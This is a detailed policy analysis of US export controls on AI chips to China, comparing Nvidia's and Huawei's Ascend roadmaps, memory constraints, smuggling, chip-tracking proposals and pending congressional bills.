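Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated as chief executive in late November, wants customers everywhere to depend on American products. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), prepared for a Senate hearing on 3 December, that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

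Huang's aim conflicts with the first one, because every Nvidia chip sold in China keeps a customer on CUDA but also adds to China's computing power. Huang would limit the damage by giving American buyers the best chips first and in the largest numbers. The senators who questioned him were not interested in that trade-off. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, was mainly concerned that the Chinese military could use American AI technology, and on that view a sale is a failure whatever Huawei does in response.

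The September roadmap bears on each aim differently.

| Aim | Sign of success | What Huawei's new timetable adds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit China's computing power | China has fewer chips than it would have had | Almost nothing, since the same memory limits output |
| Keep American AI ahead | Chinese labs cannot gather enough chips to match American ones | Little before 2028 |
| Slow China's chip industry | Chinese factories stay generations behind | Quicker product development on an unchanged process |
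| Keep China on American technology | Chinese developers build for Nvidia's chips | A further reason to plan around Ascend |

### The case that the controls backfired

Huang argues that a ban on American chips gives Huawei a large market with no stronger rival. Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, their money pays for better chips, and their developers learn to write software for Ascend. Huawei can then sell the improved product abroad. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang wrote that the United States "cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", according to *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026). *What Nvidia’s CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) describes an October interview in which he made the commercial case, calling the Chinese opportunity "large and growing" and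 saying American companies should compete at every layer of the industry, from chips to models.

Huawei's leaders say much the same. In June 2026, Eric Xu said US restrictions had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry (TechRadar, *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). In November, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, ironically thanked President Trump and credited the sanctions with billions in chip investment (Amprazis, *Ο ιδρυτής της Huawei ευχαριστεί ειρωνικά τον Trump*, 2026).

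All of them have reasons to say this. Nvidia wants the sales, and Huawei would benefit if Washington decided that sanctions were pointless. But analysts with less at stake accept part of the argument. Epoch AI writes that the controls push more computing work onto Ascend, which gives Huawei the feedback it needs to improve CANN, even though it thinks they work.

There is good evidence that Nvidia has lost customers in China. IDC counted far fewer Nvidia shipments there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and far more from Huawei. There is also good evidence that Chinese AI software is moving to Ascend, at least for inference, because DeepSeek already serves customers on it. This may be the most lasting effect of the sales bans, because DeepSeek's engineers will still know how to use Ascend if Nvidia returns.

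The evidence is much weaker for the last step, in which Huawei competes abroad. The Straits Times lists Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei has explored, but Huawei has no chips to spare for a full international launch. The comparison with 5G is also imperfect. Huawei could supply 5G radio equipment in bulk, and no American company was a leading maker of it, whereas the leading supplier of AI chips is American and makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

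Xu and Ren are also talking about different rules from the ones Huang objects to. TechRadar traces Huawei's push for domestic chips to 16 May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts sales to named firms. That was more than three years before Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The 2019 and 2020 sanctions made it hard for Huawei to buy parts and manufacturing, while the later bans kept Nvidia's products from Huawei's customers. An executive who says that sanctions forced the Chinese industry to grow is describing the earlier sanctions, so the remark is poor evidence about the later bans.

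### The case that the controls work

McGuire and Epoch AI start from the advanced lithography machines and foreign HBM that Huawei cannot buy. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete but have not stopped the company.

Under McGuire's generous assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing output would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI later estimated just under 4% for 2026, close to McGuire's generous case, so the forecast has held up so far. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both use figures from SemiAnalysis.

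Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is an imperfect way to measure the controls, because Huawei also looks worse when Nvidia does well. Huawei could double its output every year and still fall further behind if Nvidia grew faster. The two cases in which Huawei lost a foreign supplier are more informative, because they show what happened to its own products.

Huawei built the 910C largely from TSMC dies that it was not supposed to have. It had to rely mostly on SMIC for the 950, and it made each logic die much smaller. The processing score of its best chip fell by more than a third. McGuire noticed this drop in the 2025 roadmap and suggested that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. The score exaggerates the loss somewhat, since a developer who can use 8-bit numbers gets 1 PFLOPS from the 950 and only about 0.8 from the 910C. Still, a company with free access to TSMC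 would hardly have replaced its flagship with a chip with 40% less logic silicon.

Export controls also limit Huawei's supply of memory. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. Those would equal about four million H100s, more than four times what Epoch AI thinks Huawei will produce. The memory controls probably reduced Huawei's output by less than this difference. HBM is scarce everywhere, so Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for it, and SMIC might not have been able to make that many logic dies. But even half the difference would be more than Huawei's entire expected output.

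The limits also appear in the size of Chinese clusters. Harithas wrote before the end of 2025 that China could probably already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. The biggest cluster Huawei has described, with 256,000 Ascend 950 cards, was still being installed and tested in September 2026. It would equal about 128,000 H100s, roughly 11% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Harithas expected China to fall behind only later, when leading models needed millions of chips. This seems to have happened sooner for clusters of domestic chips, although China may have large sites that outsiders haven't found.

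Some of McGuire's other forecasts now look less accurate. The analysis said Huawei would have no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in the fourth quarter of 2027. Under the new timetable, the 960DT is due in the first quarter, but it beats the H200 only in memory and equals it in FP8 arithmetic. McGuire also forecast a 17-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips by the second half of 2027. That figure is now out of date, as is Epoch AI's similar one, though Rubin's lead of about nine times would still be very large.

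### Sales bans and supply controls pull in opposite directions

The bans on selling Nvidia's chips raise demand for Huawei's, while the controls on memory, chipmaking machines and contract manufacturing limit how much of that demand Huawei can meet. Much of the debate over whether export controls have backfired treats them as one policy. Either set of controls could exist without the other, and Huawei's position would be very different in each case.

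| | Huawei can buy foreign memory, machines and manufacturing | Huawei cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia can sell its best chips in China | Open competition, roughly as before 2019 | Huawei has few chips, and customers have a better choice |
| Nvidia cannot | Huawei has a protected market and can supply it | Huawei has a protected market and cannot supply it |

Huang's warning fits the bottom-left case best. Huawei was close to that case for part of 2024, when it could still get TSMC dies and Korean HBM while Nvidia could sell only reduced-performance chips in China. Huawei was still using up that HBM in 2026. Much of Ascend's recent growth therefore came from gaps in the supply controls, and is weaker evidence than it seems of what Chinese factories can do alone.

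At the end of 2026 Huawei is in the bottom-right case. It already sells every chip it can make, so each customer Nvidia loses makes the queue for Ascends longer and the price higher, but doesn't increase output in the short run. If Huawei sold all 320,000 of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for 2026 at September's price of about $37,000, the reported price increase of 20% to 60% would bring in roughly $2 billion to $4.5 billion extra. Much of that would go on more expensive HBM, and Nvidia's absence explains only part of the rest. For comparison, Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools. The protected market gives Huawei useful money, but not enough for a large, quick increase in supply.

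### How long the supply limits will last

Extra revenue could still weaken the supply controls over several years, if Huawei and its suppliers can spend it on what they lack. They probably can in memory, where CXMT is already expanding. Logic chips are harder, because ASML is not allowed to ship the machine they need. Harithas cited reports that Huawei was testing its own advanced lithography machine and hoped to make 5-nanometre chips with it by 2026. Yet the Ascend 960 will use the same SMIC process as the 950, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made machines of this kind will be ready before 2031.

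Huawei has responded by focusing on a part of chip manufacturing that the controls mostly don't cover. LogicFolding, its method of stacking layers of logic, depends on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly. Epoch AI found that the machines for aligning and bonding the layers are largely free of US controls, while those that fill the vertical connections with metal are restricted. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond single dies, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Huawei reports that stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54% and cut its power use by 41%.

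This is better evidence than an earlier launch date that pressure produces innovation. If the controls had not cut Huawei off from TSMC, it would have had much less reason to take on such a difficult technique. But the technique is far from fixing the problem for AI chips. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks would work if the dies were the size of a phone chip, but only about 1% would work if they were 800 square millimetres. Nvidia also expects to stack logic in its AI chips two years before Huawei does.

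Harithas warns against assuming that China will follow the American path. China came to lead in electric cars without mastering petrol engines, and Huawei grew large in telecoms by betting on internet telephony while its rivals made traditional switches. Stacking might be a similar shortcut, but these examples don't settle the question, because most shortcuts fail and people remember the ones that worked.

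### What would have happened without the controls?

The October 2022 rules cannot have created the Ascend chips or China's wish to be self-sufficient, because both are older. Beijing set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. In 2018, Huawei announced the Ascend line and released the first version of CANN.

Export controls could have affected how many customers bought Ascend chips. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the bans, so four years of Ascend and eight years of state funding had done little to displace it while customers were free to choose. Customers shifted after the bans, which fits Huang's explanation but also fits others. Chatbots made computing power far more valuable from late 2022, Ascend chips improved, and Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Chinese buyers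 a reason to distrust any American supplier.

Beijing's own restrictions are the hardest evidence to interpret. In 2026 Washington licensed the H200, roughly as Huang had asked, but Beijing let in only small lots. Licensed H200s made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200 products its licences covered, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its financial year.

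McGuire called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. But when the US then allowed sales of a chip with six times the H20's processing score, Beijing still held back most of the supply. It may now be bargaining for Blackwell. A simpler explanation is that it wants to protect Huawei's market and will admit foreign chips only when Chinese companies badly need them. If so, lifting the sales bans would win back fewer customers than Huang hopes.

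Without the bans, Beijing might not have shut Nvidia out. According to the AP account in ChinaTechNews, Beijing switched to encouraging domestic chips while Washington's controls were holding up H200 sales. The controls probably sped up a change that Chinese leaders already wanted, but there is no good way to tell whether by two years or by ten.

Even if Huawei makes all its chips only because of the sales bans, China would still have lost more computing power than it gained. Epoch AI's estimates imply that buying just 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output would have given Chinese companies slightly more computing power than Huawei produces in total. In an open market, they would almost certainly have bought more. McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 20% to 25%. Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025, which would buy 1.25 million B300s at $40,000 each,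 equal to about 2.8 million H100s. That is three times Huawei's 2026 output and as much computing power as ChinaTalk counts in all of China.

Smuggling and Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in both reduce that loss. Huang acknowledged the smuggling for the first time at the Senate hearing, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At the same computing power per watt as OpenAI's data centres, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of the ranges given by other researchers.

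Smuggling on that scale would be a serious failure of enforcement, but it would also weaken the argument that the controls have backfired. Chinese companies that risk buying illegal Nvidia chips evidently do not regard Ascend as a full substitute, or cannot get enough Ascends. If Chinese companies did much of the training for their recent models on smuggled chips, those models are weak evidence of what Huawei's hardware can do.

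The sanctions on Huawei itself have probably left it with a much worse AI chip than it would otherwise have. TSMC manufactured Ascend chips before the 2020 cut-off. If it still could, Huawei might now be designing for the process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, which has twice the transistor density of SMIC's best, and buying HBM from the Korean makers, but SMIC and CXMT would be weaker. Xu and Ren may be right that China's factories gained from the sanctions, though Huawei's AI customers almost certainly lost.

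### What an earlier launch date can prove

A launch date is too little evidence for Thompson's suggestion that the 960DT could release China from American restrictions. The date shows that Huawei's engineers expect to finish a design sooner than they once said, which is a reason for caution about forecasts that treat Huawei's published dates as the earliest possible. If Huawei keeps the date, it will also show that its engineers can combine more silicon and more memory in one package, which would be a real achievement under the controls.

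The earlier launch date reveals little about Huawei's access to what the controls restrict. Huawei is using the same process as before, so the date isn't evidence of better lithography. It isn't evidence of a larger HBM supply either, because Huawei gave no production volume. Huawei may also have left some slack in the 2025 plan. The announcement would look the same whether Huawei's supply problems were easing or it wanted customers to wait for its chip instead of ordering from Cambricon.

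Huawei's share of the Chinese market is also a poor test, although both sides cite it. That share rises when Nvidia ships less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. Other evidence from the next year or two would distinguish between the explanations.

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Huawei's total output grows strongly in 2027 without foreign HBM | The memory controls came too late or are losing their force |
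| The 960DT reaches few customers in 2027, or ships with less memory than planned | The memory controls still bind |
| SMIC mass-produces chips well beyond the 5-nanometre class before 2030 | The equipment controls have failed |
| Chinese developers keep their main work on Ascend when they can freely buy Nvidia's chips | The sales bans did lasting damage to Nvidia's position |
| They go back to Nvidia as soon as Beijing allows it | The damage was temporary |
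| Customers outside China choose Ascend over available Nvidia chips | Huang was right about competition abroad |

The halt in Nvidia's licensed shipments since November 2026 is a partial test of whether a protected market helps Huawei expand supply. Chinese demand for Ascend should now be stronger than ever, but the memory stockpile is nearly gone. If Huawei's 2027 output beats the forecasts analysts made before the halt, the protected market will have helped. If Huawei only raises its prices again, the supply controls are still the main limit on its output.

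## What does the roadmap mean for US policy choices?

Huawei's new timetable gives the US a reason to focus its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) if it wants to limit China's computing power, because HBM still determines how many chips Huawei can make. If the US wants to keep Chinese developers on American technology, it has a reason to sell them chips soon. The H200, the best chip Nvidia is allowed to sell in China, will lose most of its advantage over Ascend once Huawei's 960DT is available in quantity. American politicians argued for both approaches in the autumn of 2026, and Congress moved towards tighter controls.

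### What governments have done since September

On 23 September, six days after Huawei's announcement, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips through foreign data centres. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The administration did not want to go much further, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's older chips needed no more restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

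Leaders of both houses of Congress agreed to add three export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Scott had not publicly backed the bills before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Congress still has to pass the package, so the terms below could change.

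| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; act against remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules |

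Not all Republicans agree. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wants the defence bill passed without these additions, which he thinks would harm the American AI chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

Scott backed the bills on the day his committee questioned Huang. House lawmakers had already questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

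Beijing appears to have taken no formal countermeasure against the bills. In July it denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Since September it has relied mainly on import licences, granting them for small lots of H200s and withholding them for the rest. Among US allies, the Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act most vocally.

### Selling more Nvidia and AMD chips to China

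Chip sales to China add directly to Chinese companies' computing power. The best-known estimate of this increase is in McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, written just after Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and compared them with what Chinese factories could make.

An H200 can do as many calculations per second as an H100, so three million H200s would equal three million H100s. McGuire's middle forecast for Huawei was a million chips in 2026, half 910Cs and half 950s, and two million 950s in 2027. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, that is about 650,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and a million in 2027. McGuire concluded that the H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

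McGuire used Huawei's old timetable, which had the 960 arriving at the end of 2027. The new date makes only a modest difference. If all two million of Huawei's chips in 2027 were 960DTs, they would equal two million H100s, a third short of three million H200s. McGuire's most generous case had Huawei making four million chips that year. Four million 960DTs would beat the H200s, but they would need about 1.15 billion gigabytes of HBM, more than 14 times what Huawei can expect from Chinese suppliers in 2027. If anything, McGuire's estimate now looks cautious, because three million H200s would be more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output, and more than three times what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM in 2028.

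The assumption of three million chips is the weak point, because actual sales have been far smaller. Washington capped each company at 100,000 chips, so the ten buyers it first approved could have bought at most a million. Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales in the autumn quarter corresponds to about a tenth of that maximum.

But even limited chip sales to China would include a lot of memory compared with Huawei's supply. The 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong would contain about 85 million gigabytes of HBM, slightly more than Huawei is likely to get from Chinese makers in all of 2027. As McGuire points out, the United States bans exports of this kind of memory to China when it is sold separately. But an H200 licence allows the same memory to be exported inside a finished chip.

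McGuire also worried about concentration. If the three million were split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, each company would get 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times the size of the largest then operating. American sites have grown since, and such a cluster would now have about two thirds of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. It would still be nearly six times as powerful as the 256,000-card Ascend cluster that Huawei was installing in September.

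Huang and other supporters of sales reply that each H200 sold takes money and developers away from Huawei. Nvidia warned investors in its August quarterly report that its exclusion from Chinese data centres was helping competitors build up customers and developers, according to Huxiu. Prices lend some support to this argument. Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for a 950DT in September. An H200, at an assumed $25,000, does twice as much FP8 arithmetic and has a fifth more memory bandwidth. To match it on bandwidth per dollar, Huawei would have to charge about $21,000. That price cut would reduce Huawei's revenue by up to $5 billion on the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for 2026, a serious loss for a company that is financing its own chip factories.

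Whether sales would have that effect depends mostly on Beijing. Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can make, and Liang reported in August that domestic chips could not fully replace the H200. The first few hundred thousand H200s would therefore mostly meet demand that Huawei cannot, and only much larger numbers would push Huawei's prices down. Beijing can stop imports before that point. If it does, the United States will have supplied China with computing power and won back few customers.

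The argument also has a time limit, because the 960DT should at least match the H200, and AMD's MI325X is not much faster. From late 2027, drawing customers away from Huawei would probably take a Blackwell chip. McGuire describes one, the B30A, that Nvidia designed for China and Trump declined to approve. If the AI Overwatch Act became law this month, it would rule out Blackwell sales to China until about the middle of 2028. It would leave H200 sales to case-by-case licensing, as Bessent prefers, but give Congress a chance to object.

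Large H200 sales to China would reduce the supply of chips for American buyers, because HBM is scarce everywhere and three million H200s contain as much of it as about 1.5 million B300s. That is awkward for Huang, who put American buyers first in his written statement to the Senate.

### Tightening controls on memory and chipmaking machines

Controls on HBM and the machines used to make it affect how many chips Huawei can produce. Lithography controls affect both how many it can produce and how fast each one is. The 960DT needs twice as much HBM as the standard 950DT, so the new roadmap makes Huawei more dependent on CXMT's expansion.

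A delay to that expansion would matter more than the change in Huawei's launch date. If CXMT raises its HBM production steadily between the year-end levels that Epoch AI uses, about 725,000 of its wafers will become finished chips in 2028. A six-month delay would reduce that to about 535,000. Huawei would lose roughly a quarter of the chips it could make with Chinese HBM, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Launching the 960DT earlier could add at most 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. It is uncertain whether controls can cause such a delay, because CXMT may have stockpiled machines and Chinese toolmakers are improving.

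The supply of smuggled HBM is a smaller target. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that smuggled HBM goes into a quarter of the 950DTs Huawei makes in 2026, equal to about 40,000 H100s. This supply will matter more now that Huawei's stockpile is running out.

Refusing to service the lithography machines SMIC already owns could reduce output from its existing factories, while a ban on new machines only limits their growth. SMIC's machines need spare parts, adjustments and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, and its multipatterning uses them heavily and leaves little room for alignment errors. Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's restrictions on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work outright. How much the rule hurt SMIC would then depend on how often the Commerce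 Department granted permission.

The export controls have a larger gap in their coverage of the machines used for LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking layers of logic. Epoch AI checked the tools for each of the eight steps and found no controls on the tools for five of them.

| Step | Main makers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam Research's machines only |
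| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | None |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | None |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group | None |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | None |
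| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | None |

Huawei can make its first two-layer stacks with machines that are not under export controls. The existing controls will hinder it when it wants better yields or a third layer, which it will need to reach its density target for 2031. New limits on bonding machines would not affect the Ascend 960, 970 or 980, because none of them uses stacked logic. But Washington would have to act well before 2030 to affect the stacked Ascend planned for that year. Besi's worldwide orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder that March, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. Waiting gives Huawei's suppliers time to buy the machines, but a ban would give Naura a protected market, much as the bans on Nvidia's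 chips did for Huawei.

The United States cannot do this alone, because Besi is Dutch, EV Group is Austrian, SUSS MicroTec is German and DISCO is Japanese. When only one country restricts sales of etching machines, a Chinese factory that cannot buy them from Lam Research in California can order them from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt restrictions comparable to America's. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' machines, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Including the act in the defence bill has made it much more likely to pass, and his first priority is to get it removed. He also thinks the act would put European industry at a disadvantage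 (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year.

On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, stood beside him and said Europe must show solidarity with member states under economic pressure. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026) reports both remarks. It appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in a quarrel between Washington and its allies. But the Dutch have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China for years. Their public objection is mainly to Washington making the decision, which leaves room for an agreement.

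If the act became law by the end of December, the 150 days would run out in late May 2027. Huawei plans to launch the 960DT before then, and SMIC would already have made the logic dies for the first batches. At the earliest, the act could affect supply for the large SuperPoDs due in the second half of 2027, but it would more probably affect the chips of 2028.

### Stopping smuggling and remote access

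Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power, and Huawei could not replace them quickly. Replacing the rented chips alone would take about a million 960DTs, which would need more than three and a half times the HBM that Huawei is likely to get from Chinese makers in 2027. Chinese companies that lost access to smuggled or rented chips would want more Ascends, but for a year or two they would mostly have to do without replacements.

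This is the option with the broadest support. Mollman and Feldman report that at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He argued in his written statement that no company could stop smuggling by itself. Scott and Elizabeth Warren agree on little else, but both want stricter enforcement. Warren said that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged" to show which country it goes to.

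One way to check where a chip is would be to have it answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore in as little as three milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen would need at least 26. A smuggler could delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The chip would also have to sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place.

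The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but Nvidia's actions also suggest that tracking is feasible. On 30 November it announced that foreign companies whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for audits by the US government.

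The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including tracking by signal and "periodic" inspection. Operators who know the date of an inspection can move chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman is not a lawyer, and the final text may differ, but on those terms the rule might not apply until December 2027. It would also do little about chips already in China.

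Tracking chips could make legal sales to China harder. In 2025, Chinese officials suspected that the H20 could be tracked or switched off. A US law requiring tracking would confirm the suspicion about tracking and give Beijing another reason to turn away licensed chips. To both sell H200s and track them, the US government would have to persuade China that the software could only report a chip's location.

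Remote access is hard to restrict because it is hard to know who the customer is. In Hendrix's transcript, Scott complains that Chinese developers use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. November's rule covers data centres that serve companies with a Chinese parent, so a Chinese developer has a reason to rent through an intermediary whose ownership is hard to trace. Legislation would make the restriction harder for a later administration to drop, but it would not solve the problem of identifying customers.

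There is also a case for allowing some rental. An American cloud company can monitor how a customer uses its chips and cut off access if the rules change, whereas chips sold to China can't be recovered. Rental also keeps Chinese developers on CUDA. But a model trained in a rented data centre is just as capable as one trained at home, and the developer keeps it after the contract ends. The ability to monitor customers and cut off access is therefore much less useful than it seems if the aim is to limit what Chinese labs can train.

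### Competing with Huawei in other countries

The last option is to get governments and companies outside China to build their AI systems on American chips. Huang puts this first among his principles, and in July 2025 the Trump administration set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The fear behind this option is that Huawei will do with AI chips what it did with telecoms equipment.

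Huawei has been interested in markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend processors for a national AI project, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. Shilov reported that by September 2026 Huawei had shelved its global rollout because Chinese demand exceeded supply. An earlier release of the 960DT doesn't change this, because it gives Huawei a better product to export but few or no extra chips.

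Washington has also tried to discourage foreign buyers directly. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American law. It soon replaced this with a warning that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D might break the law, because the chips were probably made with American technology and without the necessary licence. The same reasoning could apply to the 960DT, since SMIC's factories use American machines. China's commerce ministry said in response that anyone who helped to enforce the American guidance might be breaking Chinese law. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur considering the 960DT would therefore have to weigh possible American penalties against possible Chinese ones, as well as the price.

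The guidance has done Huawei little harm so far, because the company has had few chips to sell abroad. The guidance could matter more later in the decade if CXMT's expansion succeeds. Even a small share of Huawei's output would be enough for a visible project such as a national AI centre. Five per cent of its 2026 production would equal about 44,000 H100s, slightly more than the cluster of Nvidia chips that Tencent rents in Japan.

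The new licence requirements in November's rule are meant to stop chips leaking to China, but they also make ordering from Nvidia slower and less certain for honest buyers in countries such as Malaysia. The United States can accept that while Huawei has nothing to offer these buyers, but it would be wise to have a quicker route for trusted buyers in place before Huawei has chips to spare, perhaps from 2028.

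Selling H200s to China could bring that date forward. McGuire argues that Chinese companies with enough Nvidia chips at home could send Ascends abroad, or build foreign data centres with the Nvidia chips, and offer both at subsidised prices. Huang expects Nvidia's sales in China to weaken Huawei everywhere. Who is right depends on whether H200s would only replace Ascends in Chinese data centres or would cut Huawei's production. If they only replaced Ascends, Huawei would have the same number of chips and a stronger reason to look for customers in Malaysia and Egypt.
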